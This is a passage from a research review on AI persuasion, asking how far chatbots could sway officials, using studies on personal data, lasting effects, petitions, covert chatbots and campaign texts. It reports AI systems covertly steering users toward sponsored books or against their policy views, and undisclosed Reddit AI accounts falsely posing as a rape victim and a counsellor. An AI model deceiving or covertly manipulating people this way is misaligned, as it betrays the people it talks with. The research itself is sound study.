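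*A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses simulated people to illustrate how better information about a person might help persuade them. Two people think camping is exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might change the first person's mind, but the second needs somebody else to organize the trip. Ministers could differ in the same way. Two might reject a patrol ship as too expensive, one because an earlier naval contract ran over budget and the other because the money would come out of a hospital programme. A fixed price would reassure only the minister who remembers the overrun.

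### A file on one official

The evidence from panels may understate what a detailed file could do. Panel participants type their reasons freely, so an AI without personal data can learn them within a turn or two. A minister may never tell a stranger that their real reason for opposing a ship is a promise to a coalition partner, but a file could reveal it. The file might also contain interests, fears and relationships that no panel study has tested, and suggest arguments that would never occur to someone writing for the general public. Such a file would improve the persuader's predictions and add messages that work unusually well on one person. Argyle and colleagues allow for this, noting that some hard-to-obtain background information might matter more than the facts they used.

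The main evidence against a large gain is that even a participant's own opinion on the issue and reasons for it, which should be among the most useful things to know, added less than a point. Knowing about the minister's promise to the coalition partner wouldn't give the AI a reason for the minister to break it. A listener's fears and values aren't easy to exploit either. Arguing from the listener's values persuaded people less than using no particular strategy did, although the AI often had to guess what those values were.

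A leading model has probably already learned a good deal about any prominent minister from news reports and published speeches, so the person deploying it would gain only from adding private or obscure information. That information is also the most likely to be wrong or out of date, and mistakes can make the AI less persuasive. If a correct guess about an official added 3 points to the persuasive effect and a wrong one subtracted 3, tailoring would help only if the guesses were right more than half the time.

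Officials may also notice that an AI is using their personal data. In the flood-barrier experiment, the AI openly mentioned what it knew about people and became less persuasive. An official who discovers that an unfamiliar chatbot knows about a family illness has reason to end the conversation and call the security service. Subtler tailoring may avoid this problem. Matz and colleagues found that telling people an ad came from an AI, and even that it targeted personality types, did not significantly change how well the targeting worked. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues likewise found that popup warnings did not remove the advantage of political ads tailored to personality (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025). But the people in these two studies were reading ads, and had no secrets or public office to protect.

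Nobody has measured what a detailed file on a real person adds to a persuasive conversation. An experiment could recruit volunteers willing to share years of emails, posts and calendar entries, and randomly give the AI the volunteer's own file, a stranger's file or none. Comparing the volunteer's own file with no file would show how much the data add, and comparing the stranger's file with no file would show how wrong information affects persuasion. The volunteers would still differ from officials in an important way, because they would have agreed to let the persuader read their records.

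## Whether the change lasts and leads to action

Almost all the effects described so far were measured minutes after a conversation ended. An official may not decide until weeks or months later, and deciding means taking action rather than giving a rating on a scale. Some researchers have questioned participants again after a delay, and some have given them a real action to take.

### Opinions weeks and months later

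A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked participants about the same policy issues again. Among people who answered both surveys, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted everyone from their three opinion experiments. Of about 4,050 people, 2,782 answered, typically ten months and at least five months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, which left the AI ahead by 1.5 points. The team had not preregistered this follow-up.

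In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Lin and colleagues estimated that 34 percent of the change in candidate preference remained more than a month later. If the 16 percent of participants who didn't return for the follow-up had gone back to their original opinions, the figure would be 25 percent.

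The 34 percent comes from comparing each person's change just after the conversation with their change a month later, and this method can find persistence where there is none. Someone who answers carelessly the first time and carefully the next two times will seem to have changed their mind and kept the new opinion, whatever the AI said. Adjusting for the first answer, as Lin and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this problem. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups, which avoids it, put the remaining effect at 26 percent, but an effect that small could easily be due to chance.

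Changes on other subjects seem to have faded less:

- In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 people took part in an experiment on whether talking with an AI makes people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The gain over the control group was the same size after two weeks as on the first day.
- *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports on chatbots that favoured either moral duties or good consequences. After two weeks, the shift towards duties had partly faded, while the shift towards consequences had not changed significantly. Each group had only about 60 people.
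- In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), talking with an AI corrected myths better than a textbook did at first, but much of that advantage had gone after two months. Both groups still did better than a neutral control group.

| Study | Subject | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Readiness to be wrong | 2 weeks | All of the effect |
| *Morally Programmed LLMs* | Moral leanings | 2 weeks | Most or part, depending on the principle |
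| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British policy | 1 month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | Over 1 month | About 26 percent, not significant |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No significant fading |
| *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* | Common myths | 2 months | A smaller lead over a textbook |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | British policy | 5 to 10 months | About 14 percent |

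### Why the estimates differ

How long a change of mind lasts probably depends a great deal on the subject. Someone who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave is unlikely to hear a good rebuttal later, but someone who has been persuaded to support higher fuel duty will hear arguments against it whenever petrol prices are in the news.

The delay also matters, but the effect doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If 39 percent of an effect remained after one month and the loss continued at that pace, less than 1 percent would remain after five months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that about 14 percent remained after a longer delay. The comparison involves different experiments and models, but it suggests that most of the loss comes early. A few people may have changed their minds for good while the others returned to their earlier views, or everyone may have kept a small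 part of the change. Either could produce the same average.

About three in ten participants did not answer the September 2026 survey, and they may differ from those who did. If all of them had gone back to their original views, the remaining effect would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. Similar proportions of the AI and human groups answered, so the missing responses cast less doubt on the AI's lead than on the size of its effect.

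Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect over time as human persuaders did. This suggests that the AI's long, instant messages, dense with evidence, don't persuade by leaving people no time to think of objections. If they did, the AI's effect should have faded faster, because opinions formed with little thought tend not to last.

### When the official decides

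If a minister talks with an AI on Monday and decides on Friday, most of the effect may remain. None of these follow-ups measured policy opinions after only a few days, but effects on other subjects had faded little after two weeks. If the decision comes ten months later, as it might with a patrol ship, a 12-point shift would have shrunk to less than 2 points on average. Requiring a month between the last meeting with an advocate and the decision might remove more than half of the effect.

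The delay would help less if the minister had acted on the opinion before it faded. In the first week, the minister might praise the ship in a speech, promise it to an ally or tell staff to stop work on the rival design. Reversing any of these would have drawbacks, even if the minister had lost enthusiasm for the ship. The persuader could also return shortly before the decision.

### Donations

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children. Of the 2,888 participants, about half talked with Claude Opus 4.6, about a third talked with one of 18 canvassers, and the others had a neutral chat with an AI. The researchers chose the charity because the canvassers' employer, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. They told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus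 to the charity.

Claude raised donations by 21.3 points compared with the control group, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. Talking with Claude made people more likely to give, and donors also gave more.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new donation. The gap between them was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so any lasting advantage for Claude was probably small. A conversation that affects only one decision would be enough to influence an official who signs a contract once, but a programme that needs a new budget every year would require the official's support again.

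### Petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person talked with an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or one for protecting trees. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

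The team also measured support for the petition, and the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both comparisons are too small to rule out a moderate link.

Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was again among the best ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies increased them by 23.7.

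These correlations compare methods of persuasion, not individuals, so changing someone's mind may still influence what that person does. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Much of the AI's effect on behaviour was therefore mobilization, or getting people to act on a view they already held.

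A minister who already prefers a patrol ship but has left the file unsigned for weeks is like a supporter of a cause who hasn't signed its petition. An AI might get the minister to sign sooner without changing their opinion. A minister who opposes the ship would first have to change their mind, and there is weaker evidence that a conversation can lead such a person to act.

### Choosing without noticing the influence

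A persuader can also influence a choice before the person has formed a preference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book (percent) |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4 |
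| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8 |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its aim | 40.7 |

The difference between 61.2 and 55.5 percent could be due to chance, so the warning and labels had no clear effect. Only 22 percent of people who talked with the promoting chatbot noticed any bias, and 15 percent did when the chatbot hid its aim.

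Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them with little enthusiasm. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices. Still, an AI that summarizes competing bids for an official could steer the official's choice in the same way.

Participants had little at stake when they chose a book. They could later keep it or take $1 instead, and between 61 and 70 percent of each group took the dollar. People steered by the chatbot kept their books about as often as the others did, which Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret as a sign of real conviction. But if most people would rather have a dollar than the book, they had little reason to resist a recommendation. In the groups that had talked with a promoting chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by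 about 5 percentage points when participants learned which books were sponsored.

### What the actions cost

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would make small commitments, and the results varied by topic. People who discussed a public policy with Gemini 3 Pro were more likely to agree to sign a petition than people who read information cards, but not significantly more likely to donate part of a bonus. In finance, people who talked with the AI were more likely to stake some of a £1 bonus on their investment plan. In health, talking with the AI did not significantly change whether people gave up part of a bonus to try a food supplement.

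*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) involved the largest sum. A little over 400 people decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 gave £26 on average, those who talked with another participant gave £28, and those without advice gave £30. The differences were not significant, although people rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. This shows that people can find an AI convincing without acting differently. It doesn't show that persuasion fails when more money is at stake, because the researchers had not told the AI to persuade anyone and it usually endorsed what the person was already doing.

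The table ranks the actions roughly by what they cost the participant.

| Action | Effect of the AI | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the researchers' money to a campaign instead of another charity | 6.1 to 11.3 points more did so | None |
| Choosing a sponsored book | 61 percent, compared with 22 percent using search | Perhaps a less enjoyable free book |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 more clicks | A little effort |
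| Signing a petition | 12.8 to 19.7 points more did so | Name, email address and campaign emails |
| Staking a bonus on an investment plan | More did so than after reading cards | At most 50 pence |
| Giving away part of a bonus | 8 to 21 pence more | At most £4 |
| Dividing a £97 prize | No detectable effect, but the AI was not told to persuade | At most £97, and only for a winner |

An official's decision can have far more serious consequences than the participants' choices. A minister who approves a contract against legal advice may lose their post or face an inquiry, and a general who misjudges an attack may get people killed. None of the participants risked their job, prosecution or injury. They didn't have to defend their choice to colleagues, and a bad choice could hardly hurt anyone else. Signing the petition comes closest to an official act because it required a real name, but each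 signer was one of many and bore little responsibility.

Some evidence covers riskier personal choices, but it relies on self-reports. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Changing careers can be a serious risk, but these people wanted advice about their own lives. A persuader may want an official to do something the official has good reason to avoid.

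Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues varied the money at stake, with bonuses from 50 pence to £4. The AI raised donations by about 5 percent of the bonus overall, and by about 4 percent of it when the bonus was £2 or £4. The effect therefore persisted at higher stakes, but £4 is still trivial for most people.

Ethical constraints limit these experiments, but researchers could still test larger or recurring donations, or ask people to defend a new position under their own name in front of colleagues. The second test would measure some of the social risk an official faces, but not the legal or physical danger.

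## What happens outside paid experiments

Outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot or never raise the subject it is meant to persuade them about. A few researchers have tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life, and American campaigns used it on voters in 2026.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group had a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

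Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect could easily be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.09 standard deviations between two of them, before adjusting for starting opinions. By the same reasoning, the true covert effect could be as large as 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation.

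Few participants may have mentioned the policy. If a covert conversation persuaded as well as an open one, and each person had at most one, only about one participant in ten would have needed to raise the topic to produce the average (0.034 ÷ 0.36). Alternatively, most people may have raised it and the covert arguments may have been about a tenth as effective. A chatbot that hides its aim can't easily press an objection or list twenty facts that nobody asked for. Some of the effect may also have faded, since a person who discussed the policy in the first week had seven more weeks to hear other views.

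Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for voters, since most have little reason to ask a chatbot about a particular economic policy. It is weaker for officials, whose work consists of such questions. A finance minister's office might ask a chatbot about fuel duty every day before a budget, which would give a biased model dozens of chances to influence it. Covert steering had a much larger effect on the people choosing e-books, whose conversations were all about the choice the chatbot was meant to influence.

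The experiment also can't show what a determined sender could do with one target. Someone trying to persuade a single minister can choose when to raise the topic, try several approaches and spend more on one conversation than a campaign spends on a thousand.

### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

An earlier field trial reported much larger effects. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people credit comments that change their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Users had not consented to an experiment and learned about it only when the moderators announced it in April 2025.

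The researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. For the first, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that the forum's users had credited in the past. The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, gave these results:

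| Who wrote the comment | Comments credited with changing the poster's view (percent) |
|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal facts | 18 |
| AI with the post alone | 17 |
| AI trained on credited comments | 9 |
| Ordinary human commenters | About 3 |

The human figure is a poor baseline because it comes from the forum's usual comments, which include hasty replies and requests for clarification, and because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. An AI that writes several careful paragraphs for each post would beat that average even if it argued no better than the forum's best human contributors.

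Some of the AI's success may also have come from lying about who was speaking. Different accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A reader who credits a comment by a supposed rape victim may be responding to the claimed experience as much as to the argument, and a human could tell the same lie. Credit is also a loose measure of persuasion, because it is a public courtesy on a forum whose members have asked for counterarguments, and it may follow a small or large change of mind. The draft never went through peer review.

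Comparing the first two rows is fairer, because both kinds of comment came from the same project and had the same sort of reader. Personal facts made almost no difference, as in the larger experiments on policy opinions.

After the announcement, the moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The trial showed that AI accounts could argue for months on a forum full of experienced debaters before the moderators learned of them from the researchers. Officials who read online comments or emails from strangers have no better way to recognize AI-written messages.

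### Reaching people and convincing them

Unlike most people, ChangeMyView users ask strangers to argue with them. A figure often used to illustrate this difference is that only 73 of about 8,000 people would talk politics with an AI for a dollar. It comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which tested how hard it is to find listeners for a chatbot. The figure appears, for example, in 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*.

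In March 2025, researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with an AI. It reached 8,253 users, of whom 248 took the survey, 102 wrote something to the chatbot and 73 wrote to it at least twice. In 59 percent of the conversations, the only text was the chatbot's opening question. A month earlier, an advertisement that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything.

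Many of the 8,253 people probably scrolled past the advertisement without reading it, so these figures don't mean that 99 percent refused. Some of those who clicked wanted only the dollar. The rate measures how people respond to an offer that reaches them while they are busy with something else.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what it costs to persuade one voter. They divided the cost of a conversation by the effect that remained five weeks after their survey experiment, about 5 percentage points. At $3.68 per conversation, for example, that is 3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter.

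For comparison, Chen and colleagues used online video ads that viewers can't skip. In the survey experiment, the video also had an effect of about 5 points, but participants had been told to pay close attention. The team therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of such an effect would remain in a real campaign. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the 1 percent estimate, which leaves an effect of 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand viewings, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter. The last row of the table shows the same calculation with the median answer.

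| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta ad without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video ad, keeping 1 percent of its effect | $0.05 | $100 |
| Video ad, keeping 14 percent of its effect | $0.05 | $7 |

The team chose the lowest answer because field experiments on real campaigns often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades. But the choice determines which method looks cheaper, and with the median answer the video beats every chatbot by a wide margin. The calculation also assumes that a chatbot keeps its full effect outside the survey. Chen and colleagues doubt this, because the conversations they collected through Meta suggested that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage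 than other people.

A campaign would also have trouble reaching enough people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The true figure may be lower because people respond more readily to a university than to other senders. A month of video advertising would win about 21,000 votes even if the videos kept only 1 percent of their effect.

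More persuasive models, such as those that beat campaign ads in the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, lower the cost of persuading each voter, but they don't give people a new reason to start a conversation.

For someone trying to influence one official, the cost per conversation is trivial and the size of the audience doesn't matter. The attempt depends on whether that official will talk, and an average over 8,253 social media users is a poor guide to that. A minister is less likely than those users to click on an advertisement, but much more likely to read a message about a contract the minister is handling.

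### Campaign texts and phone calls

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used AI systems to exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that campaigns load with approved material and instructions for engaging voters. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one. He told CBS News that he was personally "pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening.

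According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that between 10 and 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges for every 100,000 voters targeted. An hour is much longer than the typical 14-minute conversation in the contests with expert debaters, but people text in bursts, so an hour of occasional replies may contain less argument than 14 minutes of continuous chat.

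These rates measure engagement, not persuasion. People who answer a campaign's texts also probably differ from those who don't. For example, they may already support the candidate or enjoy arguing with the other side.

Part of the reluctance may be a reaction to AI itself. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), participants in the United States and Britain imagined that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them. For some, a human campaigner tried to change their opinion, and for others an AI chatbot did, adapting its arguments to what they said. The study reports a penalty both for attempts to persuade and for the use of AI. Because participants judged a described scenario, these penalties may not match what people do when they receive a real message.

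Phone calls might hold people's attention better than text. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, researchers from Brigham Young University and Purdue University had an AI call about 4,300 American adults. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, GPT-4o asked each participant's opinion on either defence spending or aid to the poor, then gave several arguments for the opposite view in one of 14 synthetic voices. The calls lasted two or three minutes.

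On average, opinions moved towards the AI's position, and further on defence than on aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. Women changed their opinions more than men, although this is only a correlation.

The calls show that an AI can persuade by voice in very little time, at the speed of ordinary speech, which matters for officials because they do much of their business by phone. But the researchers had told participants beforehand that they would deal with an AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would take such a call from a stranger. It also had no human callers, so it can't show whether AI remains more persuasive than people in speech.

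### The argument over missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, signs of it should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms, and Republicans, who spent about 90 percent of that, lost badly. If the ads had won many people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

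According to Tadepalli, foreign governments have also had little success. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, published in 2024, covered five operations. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

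Tadepalli's explanation is that the studies test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default. A door-to-door canvasser or a stranger on social media has none of these advantages. Simon similarly argues that changing someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention.

The evidence on voters' attention supports this explanation better than the election results do. AI-generated ads are not conversations, so they don't test what the studies measured. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and a party can lose for many reasons unrelated to them. The influence operations in the 2024 report used older models than the ones that later beat expert debaters.

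Even a highly effective text bot would not noticeably change an election result. Suppose a campaign texts every voter in a district, 1.7 percent reply, and those who reply move by 20 percentage points, about as much as in the best experiments. Support across the district rises by 0.34 points. If only the people who stay for an hour are persuaded, it rises by less than 0.1. Polls that miss by four points can't detect either change. The lack of a visible swing is good evidence that AI did not move millions of voters, but it would be expected whether or not the bots persuaded the people who answered them.

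Other researchers stress how little anyone can observe. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the lab yet, but judges that people understand its persuasive ability much less than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch counts building relationships, capturing attention and making a topic unpleasant to think about as persuasion, but an opinion scale measures none of these. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, finds that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether those campaigns change public opinion remains an open question.

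Some campaigns may not be trying to change opinions. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview two Clemson University researchers who followed fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. The researchers say Russian operations now rarely aim to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. Such an operation could succeed without changing poll results on support for Ukraine. It might affect an official indirectly, for example by forcing them to spend a week answering questions about an invented scandal.

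AI can also spread false claims to people who never agreed to hear from a campaign. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from it. Campaigns usually have to work to get people's attention, but people who ask an AI tool a question are already paying attention to it. It is unknown how many voters believed the answers.

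The same reasoning applies to the many people who talk with chatbots every day. They don't need an advertisement to start a conversation, so 73 in 8,000 understates how many could hear a persuasive argument from an AI they already use. The best available test of that possibility is the experiment by Kalla and colleagues, which combined eight weeks of use with random assignment and found an effect close to zero. It tested one policy and one covert chatbot, but it is still far better evidence than an election result.

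Campaigns could settle part of the dispute themselves. When a voter replies to a text, the campaign could randomly decide whether the bot argues for the candidate or only asks what the voter cares about. About 400 voters in each group would be enough to detect a 10-point effect. At a reply rate of 1.7 percent, a campaign could find them by texting about 47,000 people, provided that those who replied also answered a survey afterwards. Comparing voters who received texts with voters who didn't would be impractical, because detecting a difference of 0.34 points would take about 340,000 people in each group.

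## Listeners who are informed, committed or suspicious

Some panel participants resemble officials in that they know the issue well, hold a firm view of it, or distrust whoever is trying to persuade them. Comparing them with other participants gives a rough idea of how an official might respond. The comparison is stronger for suspicion than for knowledge or commitment, because researchers can warn a random group of participants but not the rest. They can't assign knowledge or commitment at random, and people who follow politics closely differ from others in many ways.

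### Knowledge

AI's lead over expert persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated it at 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points for those at the 75th.

These figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect, and the lead can shrink because the AI persuades less or because humans persuade more. Suppose the AI moves less informed people by 14 points and humans move them by 7. If better informed people resist every persuader, the AI might move them by 10.8 points and humans by 5.4. But the AI might still move them by 14 points while humans move them by 8.6, perhaps because informed listeners can follow a short argument without the background. The lead is 5.4 points in both cases, but only the first would reassure someone worried about officials. The researchers report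 the AI's total effect, 13.9 points, for all participants together.

Lin and colleagues used a causal forest, which repeatedly splits participants into groups, to find traits that went with larger or smaller total effects of their election chatbots. The published *Peer Review File* for their article reports that people who were more involved in politics changed their preferences less, and people who trusted AI changed them more. The effect was still significant among highly involved people and those with little trust in AI. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* likewise reports that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable.

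Education made no detectable difference, but people who were older or more involved in politics seemed to be persuaded less. Officials are often older and nearly always involved in politics, so both patterns suggest a smaller effect on them. However, these analyses were exploratory, and being involved in politics is different from knowing a particular policy in detail.

The panels also include few people with a specialist's knowledge. If knowledge follows a bell curve, the 25th and 75th percentiles are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, so AI's lead falls by about 1.2 points per standard deviation. If that decline stayed linear, the lead would be about 2.6 points for an official three standard deviations above the average participant.

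Persuasion may not rise or fall steadily with a listener's knowledge. An official who worked out a ship's maintenance costs can spot a false figure at once, which someone with only general knowledge of defence policy couldn't do. But a specialist may also recognize the force of a new argument that a less informed person would overlook.

### Commitment

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in three national elections. Participants placed themselves between the two leading candidates on a 0–100 scale, usually named the policy that mattered most to them, and then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that backed one of the candidates. The gap in final preferences between people whose AIs backed different candidates was 2.9 points in the 2024 US presidential election, 10.0 in the 2025 Canadian federal election and 9.9 in the 2025 Polish presidential election.

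These experiments had no neutral group, so each figure combines the effects of two AIs arguing in opposite directions. Compared with a neutral chat, each AI would have moved people by about half as much on average, roughly 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries.

The shift was larger among people who opposed the candidate the AI argued for. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. Science News attributed the larger US shift to Harris voters. However, Lin and colleagues told their reviewers that the pro-Trump AI was, if anything, less effective than the pro-Harris one, which supports Bailey and Torres.

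Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the smaller effect in the United States:

- Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so the AI could tell them little that was new.
- The US election was a contest between two parties, while Canada and Poland have several.
- The American version of the AI had a confusing task with people who supported the other candidate. It had to win them over and also discourage them from voting.

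Many participants had also started at 0 or 100, so an AI that backed their candidate couldn't move them any further.

The first explanation fits another of their results. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the opposing groups shrank by more than half in Canada and by about three quarters in Poland. If the AI persuaded people mainly with facts, those who already knew the facts should have moved less.

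An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs shows that Americans are not always hard to persuade. Strong opponents who talked with an AI in favour of the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those in a control group, though this estimate comes from only 99 strong opponents and its interval runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points. Among people without a strong view, those who talked with an AI in favour of the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with an AI against it.

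An extreme rating on an opinion scale is a poor sign of commitment. Someone can strongly oppose legal psychedelics without having thought much about them, and lose nothing by reconsidering. People who support a presidential candidate have often done so for years, and their friends and family may expect them to continue.

The expert contests also suggest that survey participants who oppose a position can be quite open to persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. Among people who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders. These figures don't show that disagreement makes people easier to persuade, because opponents have more room to move up the scale and some would have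 crossed the midpoint without any persuasion.

A minister who has promised voters to freeze fuel duty is more like a committed Trump or Harris supporter than an opponent of the ballot measure. The minister has probably heard the main arguments and would have to defend a change of mind in public, so even the US figures may overstate how far AI would persuade such a minister.

But officials also make many decisions on which they have no public position, such as which supplier should maintain a radar system. In those cases, they may be more like the Massachusetts voters without a strong view, although they have advisers and a duty to examine the options.

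### Weakening confidence and strengthening it

AI may be better at making people doubt their opinions than at making them surer. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4. Researchers told the AI to strengthen some people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration, to weaken others', and to have a non-political conversation with the rest. The attempts to weaken views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but the attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect.

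People who are already confident can't become much more confident, which could explain part of the difference. The experiments on conspiracy theories avoided this problem by recruiting people who were unsure, and the AI raised their belief about as much as it lowered it. An undecided official might therefore be persuaded in either direction.

The difference matters most when an official is close to a decision. If a minister is 80 percent sure about buying a patrol ship and wants to be at least 75 percent sure before signing, a small loss of confidence would stop the purchase. A rival shipbuilder would only have to raise doubts, while the ship's builder would have to bring a hesitant minister up to 75 percent.

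Lower confidence doesn't always make people less willing to act. In the US election experiment, the AI tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, but their stated likelihood of voting hardly changed. It had more success with its own candidate's supporters. Those who were not already certain to vote reported a likelihood 4 to 5 points higher than similar people who had talked with the rival AI. A minister could likewise lose some confidence in a policy and still vote for it with the rest of the government.

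### Suspicion

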